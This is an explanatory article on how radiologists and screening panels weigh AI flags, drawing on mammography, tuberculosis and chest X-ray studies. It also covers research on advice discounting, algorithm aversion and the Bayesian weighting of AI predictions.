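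The share of women flagged still varies widely. The table below adds three studies to the Scottish and German ones. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* covers a comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. For about 261,000 of them, at least one radiologist used AI.

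| Study | Tool and threshold | Flagged by AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie | Transpara, elevated risk | 14.0% | 7.2% recalled |
| AuntMinnie | Transpara, intermediate or elevated risk | 41.8% | 7.2% recalled |
| de Vries and colleagues | Mia | 14.6% | 4.5% recalled after double reading |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Transpara, highest risk score | 8.0% | 5.8% flagged by the average reader |
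| *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation* | Google | 5.7% of healthy women | 4.8% of healthy women, first reader |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Vara, "safety net" alert | 1.5% | No equivalent figure |

Part of the variation comes from the threshold. In the Los Angeles study, the same software flagged three times as many women when the researchers counted intermediate risk as a positive result. They also suggest that the AI flagged so many women partly because it couldn't take earlier scans into account. In Scotland, reviewers who decided against a recall most often gave the reason that the breast had not changed notably since the last mammogram.

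A strict threshold can make alerts more accurate and radiologists more willing to accept them. The Vara alert appears only after a radiologist has judged a scan unsuspicious, and only if the AI rates it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times (48%). Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had cancer, so at least 9% of all alerts were right. The Scottish reviewers, whose flags were right about 1% of the time, recalled 4% of the flagged cases.

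This is consistent with experts giving more weight to flags that are right more often, but the comparison is loose. Accepting the Vara alert did not always lead to a recall. The alert also conflicted with one radiologist's reading, whereas the Scottish flags conflicted with the result of double reading. The second German radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

### Learning without seeing the outcome

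Radiologists' doubts probably come from experience rather than calculation. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists, only three of them mammography specialists, a series of imaginary cases without images. For each case, the radiologists saw how common cancer was, the software's error rates and its result, and then estimated the chance of cancer. Their estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points, and how common cancer was had no significant effect on them. If radiologists overestimate the chance of cancer after a flag in imaginary cases but dismiss most flags at work, the most likely explanation is the many false alarms they have seen.

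That experience is lopsided. When a radiologist recalls a woman because of a flag, further tests show whether the flag was right. When the radiologist dismisses the flag, the woman's next screening is two years later in Germany and three in Britain. If she develops symptoms in the meantime, she may see another doctor, who has no particular reason to tell the radiologist about an old AI flag. So the radiologist remembers the flag as a false alarm, even if it marked a cancer.

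Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from women whose health records covered the next 39 months, so they could check whether women had cancer after readers overruled the AI's recommendation to recall them, which radiologists normally can't do. Pairs of readers settled the conflicts between the AI and the original first reader, along with some cases in which both had wanted a recall. The pairs overruled the AI's recommendation to recall about 2,400 times. The woman had no cancer in 2,307 of these cases and had cancer in 93, but without the follow-up all of them would have looked like false alarms.

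Radiologists would learn slowly even if they found out the outcome of every flag. If 0.9% of conflicting flags are cancer, a radiologist who learned the outcome of 100 of them would have a 41% chance of seeing no cancer. Radiologists would also find it hard to tell from outcomes that the tool had improved. Raising its specificity from 90% to 97% would increase the expected number of cancers in 100 conflicting flags from about one to three. The radiologist would notice fewer marks, but could easily go on treating each one as before. Eta, the Danish breast radiologist, changed habits only after a near miss.

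Kottler told Knowable Magazine that a single silly false positive can lead a radiologist to conclude that the AI isn't smart and dismiss it. Psychologists have also studied this reaction to errors in the laboratory.

Doctors were used to overriding computers before image-reading AI arrived. Medical-record systems warn them about dangerous drug combinations, for example, and Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that physicians typically override such warnings about half the time. These alerts follow explicit rules, so a doctor can see what triggered one and decide whether it matters for the patient. When a tool marks a mammogram without explaining why, the radiologist can judge the mark only by the image and the tool's track record. A poor record therefore gives the radiologist reason to doubt even the correct marks.

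Readers still treat marks differently depending on what lies under them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review first readings, some by an AI and some by a colleague. The radiologists rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. They also dismissed 13 marks on real cancers.

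### What dismissal costs

A 1% chance of cancer is too low to justify recalling a woman, but it can justify looking at her scan again. The Scottish reviewers settled 63% of the AI's flags within 30 seconds each. By their recorded times, reviewing all the flags took at most about 18 hours, with two or three people taking part in each decision. They recalled 55 women, and one in five had cancer, about the same proportion as among the center's routine recalls. If they had dismissed all 1,345 flags without looking at them, they would have been right more than 99% of the time but missed 11 cancers, in a group where routine reading found 106.

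Some of those cancers might never have caused harm. Four of the 11 were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, although three of the four were high-grade. Lehnen and colleagues found that all nine invasive cancers detected only by their AI had features typical of slow-growing tumors. They mention the risk of *overdiagnosis*, which means finding disease that would never have harmed the patient.

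The 93 cancers in Warren's study are a more direct measure of what experts lose by overruling a tool. The original screening had found 13 of them, while 28 were found between screenings and 52 at the next round. The readers often had good reason to overrule the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer.

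The AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, but only 9% were still marked for recall after pairs of readers settled the conflicts. That was close to the 6% that two human readers achieved under the same process. The AI had picked up signs of some cancers years early, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared when people reviewed its flags.

The loss can be much larger where the human readers miss more. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* analyzed 93,319 X-rays from county and township clinics in Yichang, China. Of 273 tuberculosis cases, radiologists working alone identified 70 and the AI flagged 229, but the AI flagged 13,515 X-rays in all. Subtracting those the radiologists also flagged leaves 12,877 conflicts where only the AI suspected tuberculosis, and it was right in 159 of them, or 1.2%. A radiologist who dismissed all of these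 flags would be right about 99% of the time but would miss more than half of the patients with tuberculosis.

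## Why a machine's opinion counts for less than a colleague's

False alarms only partly explain why experts dismiss AI results. People also give other people's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, even when it is as good as their own judgment. Psychologists call this *advice discounting*. A radiologist who overrules a machine might have overruled a colleague just as readily, so researchers can detect a bias against machines only by comparing how people treat advice from each.

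### The weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is how far the participant moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist estimates a child's bone age at 8 years 6 months, the AI estimates 10 years, and the radiologist reports 9 years. The radiologist has moved 6 of the 18 months toward the AI's estimate, which gives that estimate a weight of 0.33. Keeping the first estimate, as Dr. D at Urbanside did, gives a weight of 0, and adopting the AI's estimate gives 1. This measure works only for numbers. Readers can't partly accept a circle the AI draws on a lung scan, so studies of such marks count how often readers change their answer.

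When two judges are equally accurate, each does best to move halfway toward the other's answer, which gives that answer a weight of 0.5, because averaging cancels some of their errors. Averaging helps a radiologist and a tool less, because they read the same X-ray and probably share some errors. Most people move much less than halfway. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showed them another student's answer to each question and gave them a bonus for accurate final answers. The students gave the other answers an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5, although their advisers were slightly more accurate than they were.

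Even though they discounted the advice, their average error fell from 56 years to 45, and Yaniv calculated that giving it more weight would have reduced the error by only a further 3 to 6%. Similarly, if two people are each typically off by 10 years and their errors are independent, averaging their answers cuts the typical error to 7.1 years, and giving the other person's answer a weight of just 0.27 already cuts it to 7.8. Discounting an equally accurate adviser therefore loses little accuracy as long as the person listens at all, but the loss is larger when the adviser is much better.

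### Own reasons or overconfidence

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but see only the adviser's conclusion. A student who remembers something about nineteenth-century shipping has some evidence for their own estimate of a date but sees none for the adviser's. People who know more should therefore discount advice more, because they have more reasons for their own opinion. Consistent with this, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half.

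In a second experiment, with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was close to their own estimates but only 0.17 when it was far from them. Yaniv suggests they took a large gap as a sign that the adviser was wrong. The less knowledgeable half showed no such pattern. If radiologists behave like the knowledgeable students, they will give an AI's prediction less weight the further it is from their own.

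On this account, opacity should make experts discount a machine's opinion more. A radiologist can ask a colleague why a spot looks suspicious, but can't get an explanation from an AI that only circles the spot on a scan. Even someone with nothing against machines would then give the AI's opinion less weight than the colleague's.

The explanation has problems, though. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* cites experiments by Soll and Mannes in which people discounted advice just as much when they no longer had the cues behind their first opinion. If people were weighing only the reasons available to them, losing those cues should have made them more open to advice. They may instead search for new reasons to support what they already think. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* adds that people discount advice even in unfamiliar situations, where they have hardly more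 support for their own answer than for the adviser's.

The main rival explanation is overconfidence, since people who overrate their own judgment will see little need for anyone else's. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial advisers in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, estimated the main direction of movement and rated their confidence. They then saw an adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. The advisers were as accurate as the participants on average, yet participants gave their advice a weight of only 0.36.

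The participants were overconfident, rating their chance of being right at 69% on average when they were right 46% of the time. Those who were more overconfident also discounted advice more. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told new participants how accurate they and each adviser were. These participants were less overconfident, rating their chance of being right at 63% when they were right 47% of the time, but they gave advice practically the same weight, 0.35. They discounted even an adviser they had been told was considerably more accurate than they were.

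Overconfidence may therefore help explain why some people discount advice more than others, but correcting it didn't stop the discounting. Participants also didn't think they were better than their advisers. In the first experiment, they overestimated the advisers' accuracy about as much as their own. If radiologists behave similarly, showing them a tool's accuracy figures won't be enough to make them weigh its results correctly.

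### When the adviser is an algorithm

Experts were rejecting statistical predictions long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared *clinical prediction*, in which a person weighs the information, with *statistical prediction*, in which a formula combines it. The formulas did better at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a later analysis of 136 studies that put the formulas' average advantage at 10%.

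*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) recounts that experts were skeptical of Meehl's finding that a linear model, which adds up factors with fixed weights, could beat their judgment. Anyone can read such a formula and see why it gave a particular answer. So experts can distrust a prediction even when the model is transparent, though opacity may make the distrust worse.

*Algorithm aversion* means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this aversion. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. One group first practiced on 15 students and saw how accurate their own predictions were. Another saw how accurate a statistical model was, a third saw both, and a fourth saw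 neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

In all five studies in "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), a statistical model made more accurate forecasts than the participants. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. The effect also appeared when the human forecaster was an anonymous stranger, so attachment to one's own opinion can't fully explain it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

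Human advisers can lose trust too. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that an adviser's reputation forms quickly and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. Some of the older literature suggests that people expect humans, but not algorithms, to learn from their mistakes. That expectation would have been correct for the tools at Urbanside, which couldn't keep learning while in use. A radiologist who caught one of them mistaking a scar for cancer had good reason to expect the same mistake again.

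People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to advice from other people. Logg and colleagues gave participants identical advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The participants in each experiment were members of the public.

| Task | Participants | Weight given to "algorithm" | Weight given to "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
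| Predict how songs will rank in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whom a stranger will find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues call this *algorithm appreciation*. The difference was a little over 0.4 standard deviations in the first and third experiments, a small to medium effect. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the third experiment, and on average the researchers expected aversion instead.

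The results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also either preferred the model or were indifferent until they saw it perform. When Logg and colleagues reused the materials from one of those studies without showing anyone how the model had performed, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore probably a preference for one's own opinion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for human answers over algorithmic ones.

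People who give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's can still give it far too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the algorithm's advice as based on 314 people's estimates and the human advice as one person's guess. Participants should have adopted the algorithm's answer almost entirely, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person's.

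### Experts as judges

Unlike most of these participants, radiologists are experts at the task. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. Both groups guessed a weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, two of them about politics. The public again gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, less than the 30% typical of earlier research. As a result, they forecast less accurately than the public when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's.

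The experts treated human advisers much the same way, so this is good evidence that some experts ignore useful advice, but not that they dislike machines. They also discounted advice on subjects outside their field, such as car sales, where they presumably had no more reasons of their own than anyone else. People who make forecasts for a living may be used to relying on themselves.

Doctors can be much more receptive. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of 20 imaginary patients with symptoms that could mean bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk of the cancer, saw the result of a real risk calculator and could then revise their estimate. On average, they moved slightly more than halfway towards the calculator's result (a weight of 0.54).

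The GPs ignored the calculator in 29% of their responses, adopted its figure exactly in 27% and settled near the midpoint between its figure and their own in only 12%. Those who were surer of their first estimate changed it less. Half the GPs had read how researchers developed the calculator and how well it separated patients with cancer from those without, but this made no significant difference to how much they changed their estimates. That information described the calculator in general and did not explain its figure for any particular patient.

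One plausible reason for the high average is that GPs decide every day whether to refer a patient but seldom estimate the risk as a percentage, which is what the calculator gave them. A nodule detector, by contrast, performs a task that a chest radiologist has done thousands of times.

Many medical studies of AI advice have no human adviser for comparison, which makes their results hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, for example, found that doctors examining Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the food pipe that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. More experienced doctors were more reluctant to trust the AI. The paper suggests algorithm aversion as a possible cause, but the doctors might have disregarded a colleague's correct advice just as often.

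### The same X-ray advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, made the comparison that the endoscopy study lacked. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians in the United States and Canada. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays with a short patient history and some advice, rated the advice and gave a diagnosis. For half the participants, the advice was labelled as coming from "CHEST-AI", a deep learning model, and for the rest from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The study described both as performing on par with experts in the field. In fact, human experts had written all the advice and deliberately made it wrong in two of each participant's eight cases.

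Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from the AI. The other physicians rated it about a fifth of a point lower, which could easily be chance. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. But the two groups' results are close enough that the study is weak evidence that expertise caused the difference.

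The label had no clear effect on the diagnoses, but the accuracy of the advice did. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. If radiologists had followed Dr. Johnson more readily than CHEST-AI, the human label should have improved their diagnoses when the advice was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues found no significant pattern of that kind. Radiologists seem to have followed the AI's advice about as often as the human's, even though they thought less of it, so surveys of what radiologists think of AI may be a poor guide to how they use it.

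The experiment differs from an ordinary conflict in two ways that could have hidden a bias. The radiologists saw the advice along with the X-ray, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. Both advisers supplied findings as well as a diagnosis, so CHEST-AI in effect gave the same reasons as Dr. Johnson, whereas most real tools offer only a mark or a score. If a machine's opinion counts for less because it lacks reasons, this experiment would have removed the cause. The participants were also fairly junior, with more than two thirds of the radiologists under 35, and no patient depended on their answers.

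### Flags from radiologists and flags from AI

A Swedish screening trial provides a test with real patients. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues analyzed the mammograms of 54,991 women who joined between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently. The AI was Lunit's Insight MMG, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. If any of the three flagged a scan, a panel held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. The last column below shows the number of cancers found divided by the number of scans flagged.

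| Flagged by | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per recall | Cancers per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28.3% |

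In each of the first two rows, one reader had flagged the scan and the other two had cleared it. The panels recalled women three times as often when the reader who flagged the scan was a radiologist as when it was the AI. If they had given all three readers equal weight, they would have recalled similar shares of the women in both rows. The Scottish reviewers had been about as selective with the AI's flags, with similar results.

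Much of the gap between 22% and 3.4% comes from the panels' choices, so it doesn't show that the AI's flags were more than six times as good. Suppose a panel receives 1,000 flags from each of two sources, and each set contains 10 cancers. The panel recalls the 140 most suspicious cases from the first set and finds 9 cancers, so 6% of recalls are right. It recalls only the 46 most suspicious from the second set and finds 8 cancers, so 17% are right. The flags were equally good, but the second set has a higher positive predictive value because the panel was stricter with it.

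Cancers per flag is a fairer comparison. When a lone radiologist flagged a woman, the panels recalled her 14.2% of the time, and 3.4% of the women recalled had cancer, so about 0.5% of these flags led to a cancer diagnosis. When the AI alone flagged a woman, the figures were 4.6% and 22%, or about 1.0% of flags. The AI's flags therefore led to about twice as many diagnoses per flag, even though the panels followed up a much smaller share of them. But the number of cancers is small, and if the two kinds of flag were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 9 roughly one time in eleven.

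A larger uncertainty is how many cancers the panels missed, because the analysis counts only those found in women who were recalled. The panels didn't recall 1,800 women after an AI flag and 1,595 after a flag from one radiologist. If they missed ten cancers in the radiologist-flagged group and none in the AI-flagged group, the two kinds of flag would have been equally good. They could also have missed more in the AI-flagged group, which would make the AI's advantage larger than it looks. Finding out would require following both groups for several years, as Warren and colleagues did with British records.

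The missing follow-up also makes it hard to tell whether the panels were too strict with the AI. They had seen the images, and may have quickly dismissed obvious false alarms while picking out most of the real cancers. The 22% is an average over the women they recalled. To know whether to recall more, a panel would need the chance of cancer in the most suspicious woman it didn't recall, which the average doesn't give.

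There is better evidence that the panels were too lenient with colleagues. They recalled 29 women for each cancer they found after a flag from one radiologist alone, compared with fewer than five after an AI flag. On average, 3.4% of the women recalled after the lone radiologist's flag had cancer, and the least suspicious cases among them presumably had an even lower chance.

The same pattern is clearer in the scans with two flags. The panels recalled 57% of women when both radiologists had flagged the scan and the AI hadn't, but only 39% when the AI and one radiologist had. Yet the second group had 61 cancers and the first only 9, from almost the same number of scans. Missed cancers could hardly explain the difference, because the panels would have had to overlook about 52 among the 269 women they didn't recall in the first group. The panels gave more weight to agreement between two colleagues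 than to agreement between a colleague and the AI, although agreement with the AI was far more likely to mean cancer. They also seem to have given too little weight to the absence of an AI mark, much as Dr. I did at Urbanside.

The panels may have had reasons other than distrust of machines for recalling fewer of the women flagged by the AI. A radiologist who flags a scan can often point to something that other radiologists recognize as suspicious, while the AI may respond to features that they can't see or have learned to ignore. The panels may also have remembered years of false alarms. A study could separate these explanations by hiding which reader had flagged each scan and marking the suspicious area in the same way every time. If the panel still recalled fewer of the women flagged by the AI, the difference would have to come from the images rather than from knowing that an AI had flagged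 them.

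## How much weight radiologists give an AI prediction, and how much they should

The Swedish panels could only decide whether to recall a woman, so their decisions don't show how much an AI flag changed anyone's mind. Researchers can measure that by asking each radiologist for a probability with and without the AI's prediction, but to tell whether the change was the right size, they also need a way to work out what the probability should have been. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did both with 227 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes an experiment they first reported in 2023.

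### The experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each finding but no explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues showed or withheld the AI's probabilities, and showed or withheld the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. They used the four resulting conditions in three designs.

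| | Radiologists | Cases each | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60 | Read 15 cases in each condition and never saw a case twice |
| Design 2 | 33 | 60 | Read every case in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| Design 3 | 35 | 50 | Read every case without the AI, then again with it |

In Design 1 nobody could remember a case, but the researchers couldn't see how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changed. In Design 2 they could, provided the radiologists forgot the AI's predictions between sessions. The radiologists seem to have forgotten them, because their readings moved toward a prediction on the screen but not toward one they had seen in an earlier session. Design 3 doesn't depend on forgetting, but a second look might change a reading even without the AI.

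Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and those in Design 2 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. Before starting, they learned how well the tool had performed in earlier research, looked at 50 sample X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools before, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought this one was inaccurate. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same cases, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

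The reference standard came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, who read every case with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. Many chest findings have no definitive test, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a white patch where something other than air fills part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest.

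### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

One measure of a reader's accuracy is how often they give a patient with a finding a higher probability than a patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best formula for combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings scored 0.88, so the radiologists could gain accuracy from the AI and also improve on its predictions.

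When radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved 18.3% closer to the AI's on average, but no closer to the specialists' answers. Without the AI or the clinical history, a radiologist's probability was off by an average of 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI increased this error by 0.003, which could easily be due to chance, and made the radiologists about 4% slower. The clinical history reduced the error by 4%.

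Other measures give slightly different results, but none shows a large benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data and found that the share of correct yes-or-no answers across 15 findings rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. The meta-analysis *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists.

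The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction made smaller errors than those who didn't when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, but larger errors when it gave a middling probability. Seeing the prediction also seemed to reduce errors among radiologists who were unsure and increase them among those who were confident that a finding was absent.

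The result about confident radiologists is the weaker of the two. Agarwal and colleagues sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided reading, then compared the aided reading with that same unaided reading. A radiologist who gives an unusually low probability once will tend to give a higher one the next time, with or without an AI, so part of the apparent harm may be ordinary variation between readings. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

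### A formula for the weight

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with those Bayes' rule would give, to find out what the radiologists were doing wrong. The rule is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that evidence is in patients with the finding than in patients without it. In the earlier screening example, a flag had a likelihood ratio of 9.

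Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to attach a weight to each part:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A reader who follows Bayes' rule gives full weight to both the AI's information (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). With b = 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 9 from the AI has the effect of a ratio of 3, its square root. Agarwal and colleagues define *automation neglect* as giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own (b below d), and *automation bias* as giving it too much (b above d).

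A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The radiologist and the AI both read the same X-ray, and a single shadow may make the radiologist suspect disease and also raise the AI's predicted probability of it. The AI's prediction then adds little to what the radiologist already thinks. The correct likelihood ratio is calculated only from patients whose scans gave the radiologist the same impression. A radiologist who uses the ratio for patients in general is treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own, an error that Agarwal and colleagues call *signal dependence neglect*.

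### How a reader can underweight the AI and still move too far

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI makes a prediction that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it (a likelihood ratio of 6). If the two readings were independent, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. But the AI's prediction is partly based on a shadow in the scan that the radiologist has already taken into account. Among patients whose scans look like this to the radiologist, the prediction is only twice as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. The correct odds are therefore 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a probability of 33%.

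Now suppose the radiologist ignores the overlap and gives the AI's prediction half its proper weight (b = 0.5, d = 1). The odds become 0.25 × √6 = 0.61, a probability of 38%. A radiologist who recommends follow-up above 35% would then recommend it for this patient, although the correct probability is too low to justify it. A 35% threshold is realistic, since the recommendations in the experiment implied that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a miss, which makes follow-up worthwhile above 33%.

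The size of the error depends on how much the two readings overlap. The reader in the table ignores the overlap, and so ends at 38% however large it is.

| Likelihood ratio after allowing for the radiologist's own reading | Correct probability | Reader's probability | Reader's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no overlap) | 60% | 38% | Moves too little |
| 2 | 33% | 38% | Moves too far |
| 0.5 | 11% | 38% | Moves in the wrong direction |

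In the last row, the AI's prediction makes pneumonia more likely when taken alone but less likely once the radiologist's reading is included. This can happen with middling predictions. By the specialists' standard, about 15% of the cases in the experiment were positive for a given finding, so an AI probability of 40%, taken alone, is a reason for suspicion. But if scans that look this suspicious to the radiologist usually get 70% from the AI, then 40% is mildly reassuring.

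A reader whose only error is underweighting the AI does no worse than without it. With b = 0.5 and the correct likelihood ratio of 2, the reader would move from 20% to 26%, short of the correct 33%. Such a reader sometimes misses a change the prediction justifies, but never makes an unjustified one. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any reader with b below 1 and d equal to 1. The AI's middling predictions did make the radiologists worse, so underweighting can't be the whole explanation.

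### What the estimates show

Agarwal and colleagues estimated b and d from Designs 2 and 3, in which the same radiologist read the same case with and without the AI. They tried three assumptions about how radiologists treat the AI's prediction. The last column shows how badly each assumption fits the data, so lower is better.

| Radiologists treat the AI's prediction as | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
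| Independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Overlapping with their reading of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Overlapping with their reading of all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits far better than the other two, which is the main evidence for signal dependence neglect. The evidence for automation neglect holds whichever version is right, because b is well below d in all three. With b = 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only 1.6.

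In the pneumonia example, a radiologist with the weights from the first row would estimate 32%, almost exactly the correct figure of 33%. The match would be luck, because the same radiologist would also estimate 32% when the correct figure was 60% or 11%. The two errors can partly offset each other, so persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could make some of their readings worse unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

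Cases in which the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60% are a more direct sign of the second error. Correct weighting would have lowered the radiologists' probabilities on average, but the radiologists raised them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the unaided readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the AI's evidence.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI | Change predicted by the model | Change with correct weighting |
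|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't exaggerate the AI's evidence | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.208 |
| Exaggerates it | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.010 |
| Reverses its direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.085 |

The observed changes average about +0.002 when weighted by group size, so losses in the other readings cancel the large gain in a quarter of them. The model predicts the right direction in every row but much smaller changes than the researchers observed. Some of the gap may come from the grouping, which depends on the unaided reading and so has the same weakness as the result about confident radiologists. Correct weighting would have cut the average error by about 0.08, roughly a third, though part of that reduction presumably comes from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities and not from the AI.

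The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This contradicts a simpler explanation that Agarwal and colleagues also considered, that radiologists raise their probabilities when the AI gives a higher one but never reduce them, perhaps for fear of being sued.

The model has limits. It assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything the radiologist and the AI both took from the image. The researchers committed to the main comparisons before seeing the data, but not to this model. The proof that underweighting is harmless also requires d to be exactly 1, and the best-fitting estimate is 0.88. At that value, a radiologist who starts with a probability of 5% moves to 7% even if the AI's prediction carries no information. This shift is small, but it would usually be in the wrong direction because most patients don't have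 any given finding.

### Which radiologists gain from the AI

The weights are averages, and individual radiologists differed a good deal. For the two main findings, 48% of radiologists were more accurate with the AI. A hospital that could predict which radiologists the tool would help could give it only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which of 140 radiologists would gain from AI assistance. Neither years of experience, nor specializing in chest imaging, nor having used AI before predicted who gained. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own didn't reliably gain more.

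That last result contradicts the common assumption that AI helps weaker radiologists more, which is easy to confirm by mistake. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a case looks unskilled and also has plenty of room to improve on the next reading, so chance alone produces the pattern.

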